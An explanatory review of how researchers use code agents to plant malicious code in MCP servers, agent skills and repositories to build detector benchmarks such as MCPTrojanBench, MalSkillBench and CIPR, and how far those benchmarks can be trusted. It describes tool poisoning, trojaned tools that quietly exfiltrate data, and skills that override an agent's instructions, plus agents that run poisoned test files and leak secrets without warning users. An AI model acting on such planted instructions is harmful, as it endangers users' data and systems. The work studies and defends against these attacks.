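# Using code agents to inject attacks into software repositories: dual-use risks and safeguards for security benchmarking

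## What does it mean to inject an attack into a repository, and why do researchers do it?

Attack injection means adding malicious behaviour to a copy of a harmless program, usually to test the tools that are supposed to catch it. Security researchers used to do this by hand, but they now give much of the work to code agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task. The agent works on a repository, the folder of code, documents and change history that makes up a software project. After a successful injection, the project still does everything it did before, but it also does something harmful.

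*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an AI assistant for the local time in Kolkata to schedule a call. The assistant calls a time-lookup tool, which returns the correct time, and passes the answer on. Between the request and the answer, code that the researchers had added to the tool exchanges dozens of messages with another device on the internal network and copies out that device's configuration. The user sees only the time. When the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 a record of the network traffic and asked it to look for attacks, it classed the episode as harmless on the grounds that the user had only asked for the time.

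The part of a program that carries out the harmful action is its payload. Here the payload is the code that copies the configuration, and the rest of the tool is unchanged. Yuan and colleagues describe this formally, with t₀ as the original tool and t as the altered one. Both have the same interface, I(t) = I(t₀), and return the same output for every input x, O(t, x) = O(t₀, x), but running t also performs a covert action. A check that covers only the tool's description, inputs and outputs therefore can't detect that action. The general idea is much older than AI agents. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trojan horse* as a program that looks useful but also has a hidden, potentially malicious function.

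### The software that agents borrow

The time tool belongs to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents use these servers. The application that hosts the agent connects to a server and loads the names and plain-language descriptions of its tools into the text that the model reads. When a user makes a request, the agent chooses a tool and calls it. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the agent uses to write its reply. None of these steps requires anyone to look at the tool's code.

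Another way to extend an agent is with a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that the agent loads when a user's request matches the skill's description. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) compares skills to the packages that programmers install from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, and reports that a single marketplace hosts more than 1.6 million skills.

Servers and skills both let strangers' code onto a user's machine, which makes supply-chain attacks possible. These attacks reach victims through software they already trust or install, and they were common before agents existed. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) describe an attack on event-stream, an npm package with about 1.5 million weekly downloads that some 1,600 other packages relied on. The alleged attacker gained control of the package by asking its original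 developer to hand over maintenance. A malicious MCP server can reach users the same way, and once installed it runs with the user's own privileges and network access.

### Malicious code, planted bugs and misleading text

Researchers use "injection" to mean three different things. If they add malicious code, as in the time tool, the program itself carries out the harmful action when it runs.

A planted vulnerability is a flaw that resembles a programmer's mistake. It causes harm only if somebody finds it and supplies the input that exploits it. Ohm and colleagues point out that malicious and vulnerable code may be technically identical, and that the main difference is what the developer intended. Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014) encountered both kinds of code in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store*. Their sponsor DARPA, the research agency of the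 US defence department, had hired companies to write Android apps with hidden malicious behaviour, which the researchers' detection tool had to find. In eight of the apps, the tool also found exploitable flaws that the developers hadn't noticed. One GPS app sent the phone's device identifier to a remote server as the label of a waypoint, which unintentionally allowed whoever ran the server to link locations to a particular phone.

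Misleading text can manipulate an AI that reads it, even if the computer never runs any code the attacker wrote. Wang and colleagues studied a form of this called tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. One of their examples is also a tool that offers the current time. Its description includes an instruction to open a private key file first, which the agent follows using a different, legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never runs. In the ShieldNet case, by contrast, the description is accurate but incomplete, the model receives no false instructions, and all of the harm is in the code.

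From here on, attack injection means adding malicious code. Agent skills don't fit this definition neatly, because a skill is partly code and partly instructions. Guo and colleagues therefore label each malicious skill as code injection, prompt injection (text that misleads the agent), or a mixture in which the instructions and a script each carry out part of the attack. Results for the three types can differ a good deal, so a figure for all malicious skills may be a poor guide to the results for malicious code alone.

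### Why a detector test needs known answers

A detector can miss an attack or raise an alarm over a harmless program. Checking every alarm is tedious, but it shows how many are false. Misses are harder to count. *How to add a million bugs to a program* (moyix, 2016), a blog post by a researcher who had helped build a bug-insertion system, gives the example of a bug finder that reports 42 bugs. Without further information, nobody can tell whether that is 99% of the bugs in the program or 1%.

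To count the attacks a malware detector misses, researchers must know beforehand which samples contain an attack. They call this knowledge ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each sample, established independently of the tool under test. With it, they can measure recall and the false positive rate. Recall is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught and FN is the number missed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false alarms and TN is the number of harmless samples correctly passed.

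The false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that a detector flags, so it cannot be measured on a collection of malware alone. Without it, a useless detector can look excellent. In one of the ShieldNet results, Yuan and colleagues ran an existing network intrusion detector, Safe-NID, on a test set in which about 95% of the samples were malicious, and the detector flagged every sample. Its recall was 1, and its precision, the share of flagged samples that were malicious, was 0.95. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.974, but its false positive rate was 100%.

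It also matters which harmless samples a test includes. The original program is the cleanest comparison for an injected sample (the copy with the attack added), because the two differ only in the injection. If all the malicious samples were cryptocurrency tools and all the harmless ones were calendars, a detector could score well just by recognising cryptocurrency tools. For their false-alarm test, Guo and colleagues instead used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on one marketplace, reasoning that mistakes there would affect the most users and that attackers most often impersonate popular skills. This is closer to what a deployed detector would face, but the labels are less reliable, because the only evidence that these skills are harmless is their popularity and the marketplace's own screening.

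Labels can be wrong even when researchers commission every sample themselves. Five Directions ran six rounds of tests for DARPA in which research teams searched purpose-built Android apps for hidden malware. According to its final report, *Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity (APAC)* (2016), teams in the second round kept finding flaws the builders had not intended, from simple bugs to real security problems. Reporting one of these was wrong according to the answer key, even though the analyst was arguably right about the app. Five Directions responded with a question-and-answer service, the Oracle, to keep analysts focused on the intended malware. Injected samples have the same problem when the original repository already contains flaws.

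### From collected malware to code agents

The obvious source of labelled attacks is malware that real attackers have distributed, known as in-the-wild samples. Ohm and colleagues assembled the first manually curated dataset of malicious open-source packages from real attacks. They identified 469 packages using security advisories, a vulnerability database and research blogs. Registries tend to remove malicious packages once someone reports them, so the researchers searched old mirrors, internet archives and research collections for the code, and recovered 174 packages. They knew of ten malicious packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, but could obtain none of them. Such collections are valuable because they contain real attacks, but they are small and include only attacks that have been both attempted and detected.

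Researchers who write new attacks by hand don't have to depend on luck. In an evaluation that Ernst and colleagues describe, DARPA hired five companies, where 20 people produced 72 apps, 57 of them containing Trojans, in batches over eight months. The companies first surveyed real mobile malware, then invented some of their own and aimed part of it at known weaknesses of the detection tool. Knowing which apps contained Trojans made a proper comparison possible. On one batch, a control team using existing tools took an average of 9.5 hours per app and classified 60% correctly, while the researchers using their own tool averaged 42 minutes and classified 80% correctly. The test was demanding, but it produced few Trojans for the work involved.

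Bug-finding research had the same shortage and addressed it earlier by automating bug insertion. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues noted in *LAVA* (2016) that one set of fourteen well-documented historical bugs had taken about six months to assemble. Their system, also called LAVA, runs a program on a sample input, tracks where that input's data goes, and makes small edits to the source code so that one particular input value causes a memory error. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it, which shows that the bug is real. LAVA could add a serious bug to a program of 13,000 lines in about 15 seconds, and the researchers put thousands of bugs into eight real programs.

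LAVA was that fast because it only inserted out-of-bounds memory reads and writes into C programs for Linux. Malicious behaviour is harder to reduce to a single pattern. Code that copies a device's configuration, for example, has to fit the language, framework and structure of its host program, which vary between repositories. Like a human programmer, a code agent handles this variation by reading the project first.

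Yuan and colleagues gave a commercial code agent a set of real MCP servers, written in different languages and frameworks, and had it find the code behind each tool and add malicious behaviour without disturbing the interface. The resulting benchmark, MCPTrojanBench, contains 24,756 injected samples made from 139 servers and 29 kinds of attack. That is far more than DARPA's 57 Trojans, but the counts are not directly comparable. Each MCPTrojanBench sample is one combination of server, tool and attack, so the same 29 behaviours recur across more than a thousand tools, whereas the hired companies devised malware against a particular opponent and adjusted it as results came back. LAVA had already planted bugs in the thousands, but the agent made it possible to add malicious behaviour on that scale to code that neither the researchers nor the agent had written.

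People still did some of the work, though it shifted from writing samples towards checking them. Yuan and colleagues had to register accounts for servers that required a login. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 malicious skills automatically and had two security researchers examine 300 of them by hand to check the labels. An injection pipeline is an automated process that both produces injected samples and checks them.

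### The dual-use problem

Research is dual-use when the same knowledge, tools or materials can serve both protective and harmful ends. A pipeline that turns harmless software into convincing malware is an example, and concern about such misuse predates code agents. In 2016, moyix considered the objection that LAVA might help someone slip a backdoor into legitimate software, and thought it mostly misplaced. An attacker needs only one backdoor and can write it by hand. Adding millions of bugs would require so many changes to the source code that they would be very hard to hide, and LAVA's bugs did not look like mistakes a programmer would naturally make, so a human reviewer would probably spot them. But moyix conceded that LAVA's analysis, which finds suitable places in a program, might save an attacker some time.

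This was a good argument about LAVA, but it relied on the tool being useful only in bulk and on its output looking unnatural. A code agent may have neither limitation. Researchers use an agent because it can fit an addition to the surrounding code, and it can do so for one repository as well as for a thousand. Determining whether that gives attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere requires evidence beyond moyix's reasoning about an earlier tool.

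The other concern is that injected attacks could escape the experiment. A sample with a live payload is working malware, whatever its makers intended, and a copy that leaves the laboratory can harm people unconnected to the research. The agents that build or run the samples can also execute code and may reach systems outside the test. Ohm and colleagues had encountered milder forms of both concerns by 2020. They offered their dataset for free but, for ethical reasons, granted access only on justified request. While compiling it, they also excluded 59 packages that turned out to be proofs of concept published by other researchers.

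## How have published benchmarks been built with code agents?

In most published pipelines, researchers collect harmless projects, choose the kinds of malicious behaviour they want, and have an agent or a language model make the changes. They then run each altered project in isolation and keep it only if they can observe the intended behaviour, a step known as runtime verification. A model asked for malicious code sometimes produces code that crashes, never runs or does something else. Without this check, those failures would stay in the benchmark labelled "malicious", and a detector would lose marks for passing harmless programs.

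MCPTrojanBench, a set of altered MCP servers, and MalSkillBench, a set of agent skills, both follow this sequence. They differ in how the attacks were chosen and in what a sample had to do to count as verified.

### Choosing the projects and the attacks

Yuan and colleagues collected servers for MCPTrojanBench from the official MCP repository and community lists. They built each server, connected it to an agent and recorded the tools it offered, dropping any server that would not build or run on Linux. The finished benchmark has 139 servers, which offer 1,226 tools in total.

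The attacks come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The researchers' detector reads network traffic, so they considered only techniques that are visible in it. A language model judged whether each technique could run realistically in a container, an isolated environment for running software. The researchers then tested a script for each remaining technique and kept those that left a recognisable pattern in the recorded traffic.

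Twenty-nine techniques passed the selection, but some overlap. Five are different ways of finding other machines on a network, and all five have the same description in the researchers' list. The selection also excludes techniques that affect only the user's own machine, such as deleting files. Every payload runs each time an agent calls the tool, so the benchmark has no attacks that wait for a particular time or condition.

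Guo and colleagues had collected 703 malicious skills published by real attackers, but 609 of these were meant to deliver malware, and two accounts had uploaded 569 of them. A benchmark made only from these skills would have tested detectors on little more than a few campaigns. The researchers therefore drew up a grid of possible attacks and set out to fill every cell.

The grid has three dimensions: the type of attack (code, instructions or a mixture), the malicious behaviour, and the way the attack fits into the skill. Nine of the 15 behaviours act on the computer, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. The other six act on the agent, for instance by changing its goals, and only instructions can deliver them. Code attacks have four possible placements, and the other two types have three each. The number of cells is therefore

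9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 36 + 45 + 27 = 108,

where the terms stand for code, instructions and mixed attacks. To supply the harmless side, the researchers gathered 3,458 popular skills from a marketplace, spread almost evenly over 12 subject areas.

### Making the change

Yuan and colleagues used a code agent, Cursor Agent, to write a script for each technique and add it to the tool's code. The scripts contained placeholders for network addresses, which the researchers filled in when they ran the samples. They varied the addresses so that a detector could not succeed by memorising one.

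MalSkillBench relied less on a code agent. A language model wrote each malicious skill, using a harmless skill as a template and drawing on known attacks from confirmed malicious Python packages and published collections of manipulative prompts. Most of the samples are therefore old attacks in a new format. Guo and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to malicious skills in circulation whose code closely matches that of earlier malicious packages.

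For each skill, the model also had to list what an observer should see if the attack worked, such as a connection to a particular address. The pipeline later checked the skill against this list. Code agents first became involved during this check, as users of the finished skills.

### Checking that the attack ran

Yuan and colleagues verified samples in MCPTrojanBench by temporarily adding a canary to the malicious script. The canary sends a harmless network signal that shows the script has run. A language model wrote several ordinary requests for each tool, and an agent tried to carry them out. The researchers kept the sample if the agent called the tool and the canary's signal appeared in the recorded traffic. They then removed the canary and recorded the traffic again so that detectors could not learn to look for it.

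A pass proves that an agent doing ordinary work will trigger the added code, which matters because an agent editing an unfamiliar repository might easily put code where nothing runs it. The attack could still miss its aim, since a script could send the canary and then fail. The earlier trial of each technique makes this less likely, but it tested the technique alone and not inside every tool. The targets were also part of the researchers' own test network, so even a complete success there would be little evidence of how the attack would perform against a defended company network.

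The check also doesn't test whether the tool still returns the same output as the original, which the researchers' definition requires. Neither condition for keeping a sample compares the two outputs, so whether a sample meets this requirement depends on how well the code agent did its job.

Guo and colleagues watched for the attack itself instead of adding a signal. They installed each candidate skill in a container with OpenCode, an open-source code agent, and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, monitoring software recorded the files, network connections and programs used by the agent and anything it started.

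Two tests compared this record with the list of expected behaviours. A fixed rule looked for exact matches, such as a connection to a listed address. A language model, different from the one that wrote the skill, also judged whether each behaviour had occurred and gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A skill S with a set E of expected behaviours passed under this condition:

pass(S) ⇔ for at least one e in E, m(e) is true or conf(e) ≥ 0.7.

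Here m(e) is true if the rule found a match for behaviour e, and conf(e) is the model's confidence that e occurred. A skill passed if it met either test for at least one behaviour, so a skill designed to read a private file and send it to an attacker could in principle pass after only reading the file. But most samples with malicious code did much more than the minimum. The median code attack left seven pieces of matching evidence, and the median mixed attack left six.

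Attacks made only of instructions are harder to verify, because they may change nothing except what the agent writes. The pipeline searched the agent's reply for telltale phrases, but it relied mainly on the judging model to decide whether the agent had behaved as the attacker intended, noticed the attack and refused, or carried on as normal. Only the last outcome counted as a failure. Guo and colleagues reason that a refusal shows the skill contains something a well-behaved agent recognises as an attack.

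This is a sensible way to label samples for a detector, which should flag the skill whether or not a particular agent follows its instructions. But it means that a verified instruction attack may never have worked on any agent. The paper's summary says the pipeline admits only samples whose malicious behaviour "fires" in the container, which is too strong a claim for this part of the benchmark.

Two researchers reviewed 300 generated skills by hand, 100 of each type, and agreed with every label. With no errors in 100, the true error rate for each type is probably below about 3%. However, the reviewers could see the pipeline's own evidence, and they judged only whether each skill was malicious and correctly classified, not whether the attack would succeed against another agent.

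Researchers who plant vulnerabilities can use a stricter check. *CyberForge* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training security agents, sets two conditions. The project's existing tests must still pass after the change, and an exploit for the flaw must work on the altered version but fail on the original. The tests give some assurance that the program still works, and the comparison shows that the change caused the flaw. Success depends on these results, not on the agent's own report.

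Malicious code needs no special input to trigger it, so the second condition doesn't apply exactly. Researchers could still test directly whether a sample behaves normally apart from the attack by running the original and altered programs on the same requests and comparing their outputs and side effects. This would probably take much more work, since many servers depend on outside services whose responses change between runs.

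### How often the attempts succeeded

MalSkillBench's pipeline produced 3,757 candidates, of which 3,214 passed. Guo and colleagues give the results for each type of attack:

| Type of attack | Candidates | Verified | Yield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Mixed | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |
| Instructions | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
| Total | 3,757 | 3,214 | 85.6% |

When a skill failed, the pipeline gave the generating model any cause it could identify and had the model retry up to three times. The yields therefore seem to measure success after any retries rather than on the first attempt. All 108 cells of the grid ended up with at least one verified sample.

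The gap between code and instructions comes mostly from the six behaviours aimed at the agent itself. Of the candidate instructions for actions on the computer, such as collecting passwords, 88.2% passed, compared with only 72.0% of those meant to change the agent's role, goals or answers. The lowest pass rate, 63.3%, was for instructions meant to make the agent disregard its earlier instructions.

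Guo and colleagues conclude that instruction attacks are harder to turn into working attacks than code attacks, and that the differences come from the attacks rather than the generator. The numbers fit that conclusion but don't rule out other explanations. A fixed rule can recognise a code attack from the records it leaves, while a model judges most instruction attacks, so the yield depends partly on how visible an attack is. It also depends on the agent in the container. A more cautious agent might lower the yield by ignoring more of the malicious instructions, or raise it by refusing them openly, since an open refusal counts as a pass. The 75.8% is best understood as the share of instruction attacks that produced some visible reaction.

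MCPTrojanBench contains 24,756 malicious samples, about 70% of the 35,554 possible combinations of its 1,226 tools and 29 techniques. These figures don't give a success rate, because some of the missing combinations may have failed and others may never have been attempted.

### What the totals count

Verifying that each sample is malicious does not rule out near-copies of one attack, which will all pass if the original does. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) combined malicious skills from 11 public sources and removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in formatting. This reduced MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills to 3,430. The 3,944 were made up of the 3,214 generated skills, the 703 from real attackers and 27 from the test files of existing detectors. The 3,430 are not broken down by origin, so the duplicates may come largely from the real attackers' campaigns.

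Looser similarities are more common. Across all the sources, Wang, Liu and colleagues found 7,539 distinct malicious skills, which they grouped into 4,588 families with similar text or structure. They also found 34 skills that one source labelled malicious and another harmless. Some sources based their labels on watching an attack run, some on human review, and others on having built the attack themselves, so a combined total mixes labels backed by different kinds of evidence.

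MCPTrojanBench deliberately repeats each tool, with about 20 different attacks on average and a single harmless version. A random split could put the same tool in both the training and test data, giving a detector an unfair advantage. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by splitting the benchmark by server, with 30 servers for training and the other 109 for testing. They also kept three of the techniques and 17 server categories out of the training data to test their detector on unfamiliar cases.

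### CIPR: one attack, many requests

A benchmark can also have many instances but few attacks. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), which has 1,920 instances. The researchers used scripts rather than a code agent to add one simple, publicly documented data-theft command to 20 real repositories, in two layouts. AI models helped with other tasks, such as rewording requests and judging whether an agent had warned its user.

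CIPR varies the user's behaviour. The researchers asked code agents to do four common jobs: install a project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. They worded each request in four ways, three of them based on real prompts posted on social media. The agent had no extra guidance, ordinary skills, or skills with added security rules. There were 4 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 2 = 1,920 combinations, each a single agent run.

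CIPR therefore tests agents, not detectors, and its check on success is stricter than those of the other two benchmarks. The researchers planted a secret in the container and set up a mock server to stand in for the attacker's. An attack succeeded only if the secret reached that server. Such a check is much easier to build for CIPR's single attack than it would be for 29 techniques or 108 kinds of skill.

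In the main experiment, with OpenAI's agent Codex running GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs in which the user asked for tests, 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Zhu and colleagues found that the agent usually read the altered file in both testing and installation runs. After reading it, the agent warned the user in only 11.3% of testing runs, compared with 35.7% of installation runs. The researchers suggest that an agent treats test files as something to run and installation files as something to inspect.

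Adding security rules made warnings more common but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 49%). The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this. In one passage, the explanation is that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the attack, while in a later case study it is that the agent does less work and never reaches the malicious code.

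These results come from one attack, so the percentages could be quite different for another. The design gives a clean comparison between requests because the attack stays fixed while the request changes. MCPTrojanBench and MalSkillBench are better suited to comparing attacks because they include many more.

### Filling categories or beating a defender

The pipelines behind MCPTrojanBench and MalSkillBench are both designed to produce samples for set categories. Yuan and colleagues kept a sample if its code ran, whether or not a detector could recognise the resulting traffic. In MalSkillBench, the pipeline rewrote a sample when verification showed that an expected behaviour had not appeared. Neither process used a detector, so the researchers did not select samples for being hard to detect.

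These samples may therefore be easier to detect than malware from a determined attacker, who can test it against the same detectors before releasing it. *SkillsMetric* (2026) presents a smaller collection of 266 malicious skills, 199 of which its makers produced by adding payloads to real skills. The paper acknowledges that artificial injection cannot fully reproduce a determined attacker's disguises, and treats the collection as a lower bound on how difficult detection is.

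A pipeline can also optimise its samples against a defender. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes having a vulnerability injector compete with a detector.

The difference affects how to interpret results. If a detector catches 90% of the samples in a benchmark that fills categories, that rate applies to attacks that were not designed to evade it. If researchers keep only samples that have already beaten a defender, the selection partly explains a high success rate against that defender. The rate shows that such attacks exist, but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

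MalSkillBench falls partly on both sides of this distinction. A code attack leaves evidence only if the agent in the container follows the skill, so a skill that the agent declined to run could fail verification and be sent back for rewriting. The process may therefore have favoured code attacks that OpenCode would carry out, even though Guo and colleagues were only trying to get working samples.

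## What do these benchmarks show, and how far can they be trusted?

MCPTrojanBench shows that checking a tool's description and answers is a poor way to find malicious code inside it. Yuan and colleagues tested three scanners that check tools without running them, and two language models that read the agent's requests to a tool and the tool's responses. None of the five had an F1 score above 0.051. The researchers' own detector, ShieldNet, scored 0.998 by reading the network traffic recorded while a tool runs. In an April 2026 version of the paper, two of the scanners scored about 0.17, which would still make them nearly useless.

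F1 combines recall and precision. In terms of attacks caught (TP), false alarms (FP) and attacks missed (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The formula leaves out the harmless samples that a detector correctly passes, which is why Safe-NID could flag everything and still score 0.974. The table below therefore also gives the false positive rate. Its recall figures are approximations calculated from the other results and the benchmark's mix of samples.

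| Detector | What it reads | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Requests and replies | 3% | 2.2% | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | Requests and replies | 1% | 1.3% | 0.027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Network traffic | 85% | 34.4% | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.2 | Network traffic | 73% | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained for the task | Network traffic | 83% | 94.2% | 0.884 |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.998 |

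The two models that read only requests and replies flagged malicious tools about as often as harmless ones, so they did little better than guessing. The benchmark's design makes this likely, since an altered tool is meant to keep its original description and output. The models' scores show that such attacks get past a common kind of check, but they don't measure how well the models recognise attacks in general.

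When given network traffic, the same models caught most attacks but also raised many false alarms. Newer models did too. When Yuan and colleagues scored each recording separately, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each flagged about 13% of the harmless recordings, compared with 0.8% for ShieldNet. The general-purpose models often mistook routine messages between containers for an attacker's search for other machines.

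ShieldNet is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, trained further on about 6,000 labelled examples from the benchmark. Before this training, the model flagged harmless tools more often than malicious ones. The clearest defensive benefit of the injected samples is probably that they supplied the labelled examples that made a small detector work, at least on other samples from the same benchmark.

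### Detectors for agent skills

Detectors did better on MalSkillBench, but none combined high recall with few false alarms. Guo and colleagues tested nine skill-checking tools in 12 configurations. The software company Sentry's scanner, which uses a language model, had the best F1 score (88.6%). It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones (23.4%). A scanner from the security company Snyk flagged only 82 harmless skills but missed 71% of the malicious ones.

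The results also depended on the type of attack. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, caught 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the instruction-only attacks. In the detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks and the other detectors dropped sharply, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing on them.

Older security tools worked poorly on skills. Guo and colleagues tested 11 that other developers had built for software packages or prompt injection. Some caught nearly all the malicious skills only because they flagged nearly every skill, and one flagged all 4,000 harmless ones. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection defence didn't help much. Guo and colleagues argue that whether a skill is malicious often depends on how its code, instructions and advertised purpose relate, which tools that each examine one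 part can't judge.

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six detectors on 1,477 skills from seven datasets and examined the errors to see why detectors fail. The most common reason for a false alarm, at 36% of the findings they examined, was access to passwords, keys or local files that the skill had a legitimate reason to use. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key.

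The researchers used this analysis to rewrite the instructions of skill-vetter, a detector that runs on a code agent. The detector's average F1 score rose in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

### Which samples are unrepresentative?

Guo and colleagues also tested the detectors on 703 in-the-wild skills. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of these skills but only 21.6% of the full benchmark. Snyk's scanner also did better on the in-the-wild skills, catching 77.2% of them compared with 28.7% of the full benchmark. AI-Infra-Guard did worse on them, at 74.0% compared with 86.6%.

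According to Guo and colleagues, the real samples are too narrow to show which detector is better. Two accounts were behind 81% of the uploads, and 86.3% of the skills shared one delivery pattern, in which they told the user or agent to install malware presented as a required program. Only 12 skills attacked the agent itself, for example by changing its goals. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. On this reading, its 87.9% score mostly reflects how well antivirus engines recognise one kind of attack.

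The other possibility is that the generated samples don't resemble real attacks, and the published figures give this some support. Across the whole benchmark, VirusTotal caught 73.3% of the skills that delivered malware. This category had 609 real skills and 220 generated ones, so nearly all the skills VirusTotal caught must have been real. Even if all 27 samples from detectors' test files also belonged to the category, VirusTotal would have caught fewer than one in ten of the samples that didn't come from real attackers. The narrow mix of real attacks can't explain this gap, because the gap appears within a single kind of attack.

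A likely reason is that antivirus engines recognise files and addresses that somebody has already reported. Guo and colleagues found their real samples through public disclosures, so security companies had often had time to add those samples to their databases. Nobody has reported a newly generated skill, so it may resemble an attack on its first day better than an old sample does, but it may also lack the working malware that a real malicious skill would download.

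The researchers' search method may also have made the real attacks look more uniform than they are. After finding a malicious skill, they looked for others from the same account, which is a sensible way to recover a campaign but over-represents attackers who upload in bulk. Malicious skills that nobody had noticed were much less likely to enter the collection.

The change in rankings is smaller than Guo and colleagues suggest. They describe the two rankings as almost opposite and name Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal as the leaders on real skills. But their breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's scanner caught at least 92% of the real skills, more than VirusTotal did. Sentry's scanner, the best detector on the full benchmark, was therefore still among the best on real attacks, and the large changes in rank were further down the list.

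Yang and colleagues re-examined the same 703 skills, all of which Guo and colleagues' two reviewers had judged malicious. Removing duplicates left 193. Yang's team confirmed 148 of these as malicious, classed 19 as harmless, and excluded the rest because their intent was unclear or they were risky but not malicious. Even experts who read the code can therefore disagree about whether a skill is an attack or just careless.

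With the duplicates gone, detectors' F1 scores were generally lower and more varied on the two datasets of real skills than on the generated ones. On one of the real datasets, AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.79 with one language model and 0.16 with another. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between real and generated datasets to the fact that each generated dataset follows its own planned patterns, while real skills come from many authors.

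However, part of the difficulty came from the harmless skills. All 34 in that dataset were originally labeled malicious, and the researchers reclassified them only after review. They look unusually suspicious, so a low score on this dataset doesn't by itself show that real attackers hide their work better.

Both objections to the samples can be true. Real collections overrepresent large, detected campaigns, and generated ones overrepresent whatever their makers thought to include. It makes sense to report the two separately, as both groups of researchers did. A generated set can show that a detector misses a whole category of attack, but not how common that category is.

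Detectors can also be tested on recent real attacks. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a detector for malicious packages that uses language models. Because these models may have seen older malware during training, the paper tests the detector on 260 Python and JavaScript packages released after January 2025, later than either model. It reports that the detector still performed well, though slightly better on older packages, which might reflect the models' training. Using real packages avoids the patterns of artificially generated attacks, but it leaves out attacks that nobody has found.

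### Training and testing on the same source

A detector can also learn patterns specific to a dataset instead of the signs of an attack. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *MaliciousSkillBench*, which combines skills from many public sources. They trained simple classifiers on the words in each skill's instructions and tested them in three ways. They scored each test by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless skills.

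The best classifier scored 0.932 when the researchers split the skills at random. Keeping malicious skills with similar text or structure on the same side of the split lowered the score only to 0.916, but the score fell to 0.665 on three sources excluded from the training data.

The classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the new sources, but it also wrongly flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% in the random test. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in its training sources and flagged those that looked different. One source supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills, so the 62.4% figure could be quite different with other sources.

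Yuan and colleagues' split by server is closer to the second of these tests than to the third. ShieldNet did equally well on server categories it had not seen. But the same code agent wrote the attacks in both the training and test sets, and every recording came from the researchers' own test network.

ShieldNet had F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982 on the three attack techniques withheld from training, but two of these techniques were similar to attacks in the training data. One was a general technique, and the training data included a specific form of it. ShieldNet usually labelled another as the most similar technique it had been trained on. The result is good evidence that ShieldNet can recognise variations on known attacks, but weaker evidence that it can recognise wholly different ones.

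Yuan and colleagues instead argue that ShieldNet learned what normal agent traffic looks like and therefore flags any activity that the user's task doesn't explain. If so, it may well catch new attacks, but its false positive rate will depend on how closely normal traffic elsewhere resembles traffic in the laboratory. The false alarms are consistent with this explanation, since they were mostly for tools that had good reason to exchange data with outside services, such as social media and market-data tools. A test on servers and attacks from an independent group would help settle the question.

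Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, had a language model generate records resembling three families of Android malware, then compared them with real records as training data for classifiers. Classifiers trained on real records were nearly perfect, and adding synthetic records made them slightly worse. Training on synthetic records alone gave mixed results, depending on the malware family.

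These records were tables of features, such as counts of the operations an app performs, and the researchers ran no apps to produce them. Injected samples are less artificial, because a real program runs and the malicious code does something that monitoring software can record. The study still gives reason for caution about detectors trained only on generated attacks. Rollinson and Polatidis also cite earlier work by Chalé and Bastian on network intrusion, in which training on synthetic traffic worked less well unless at least 15% of the data was real.

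### One generator and attacks that always run

A single language model wrote all 3,214 generated skills in MalSkillBench, using settings that allowed little random variation. If that model tends to name files or phrase instructions in a certain way, a detector could learn to recognize those patterns. To counter this, Guo and colleagues started from thousands of different known attacks and used each only once. The problem is also limited because the detectors they tested had not been trained on the benchmark, but it will affect anyone who trains a detector on the released samples.

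Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts across their combined sources. A classifier given only the format of a skill reached a macro-F1 of just 0.486 on the random split, so formatting alone is not enough to classify skills reliably. Removing standard template text didn't close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources. The classifiers had learned source-specific features that were spread more widely through the text.

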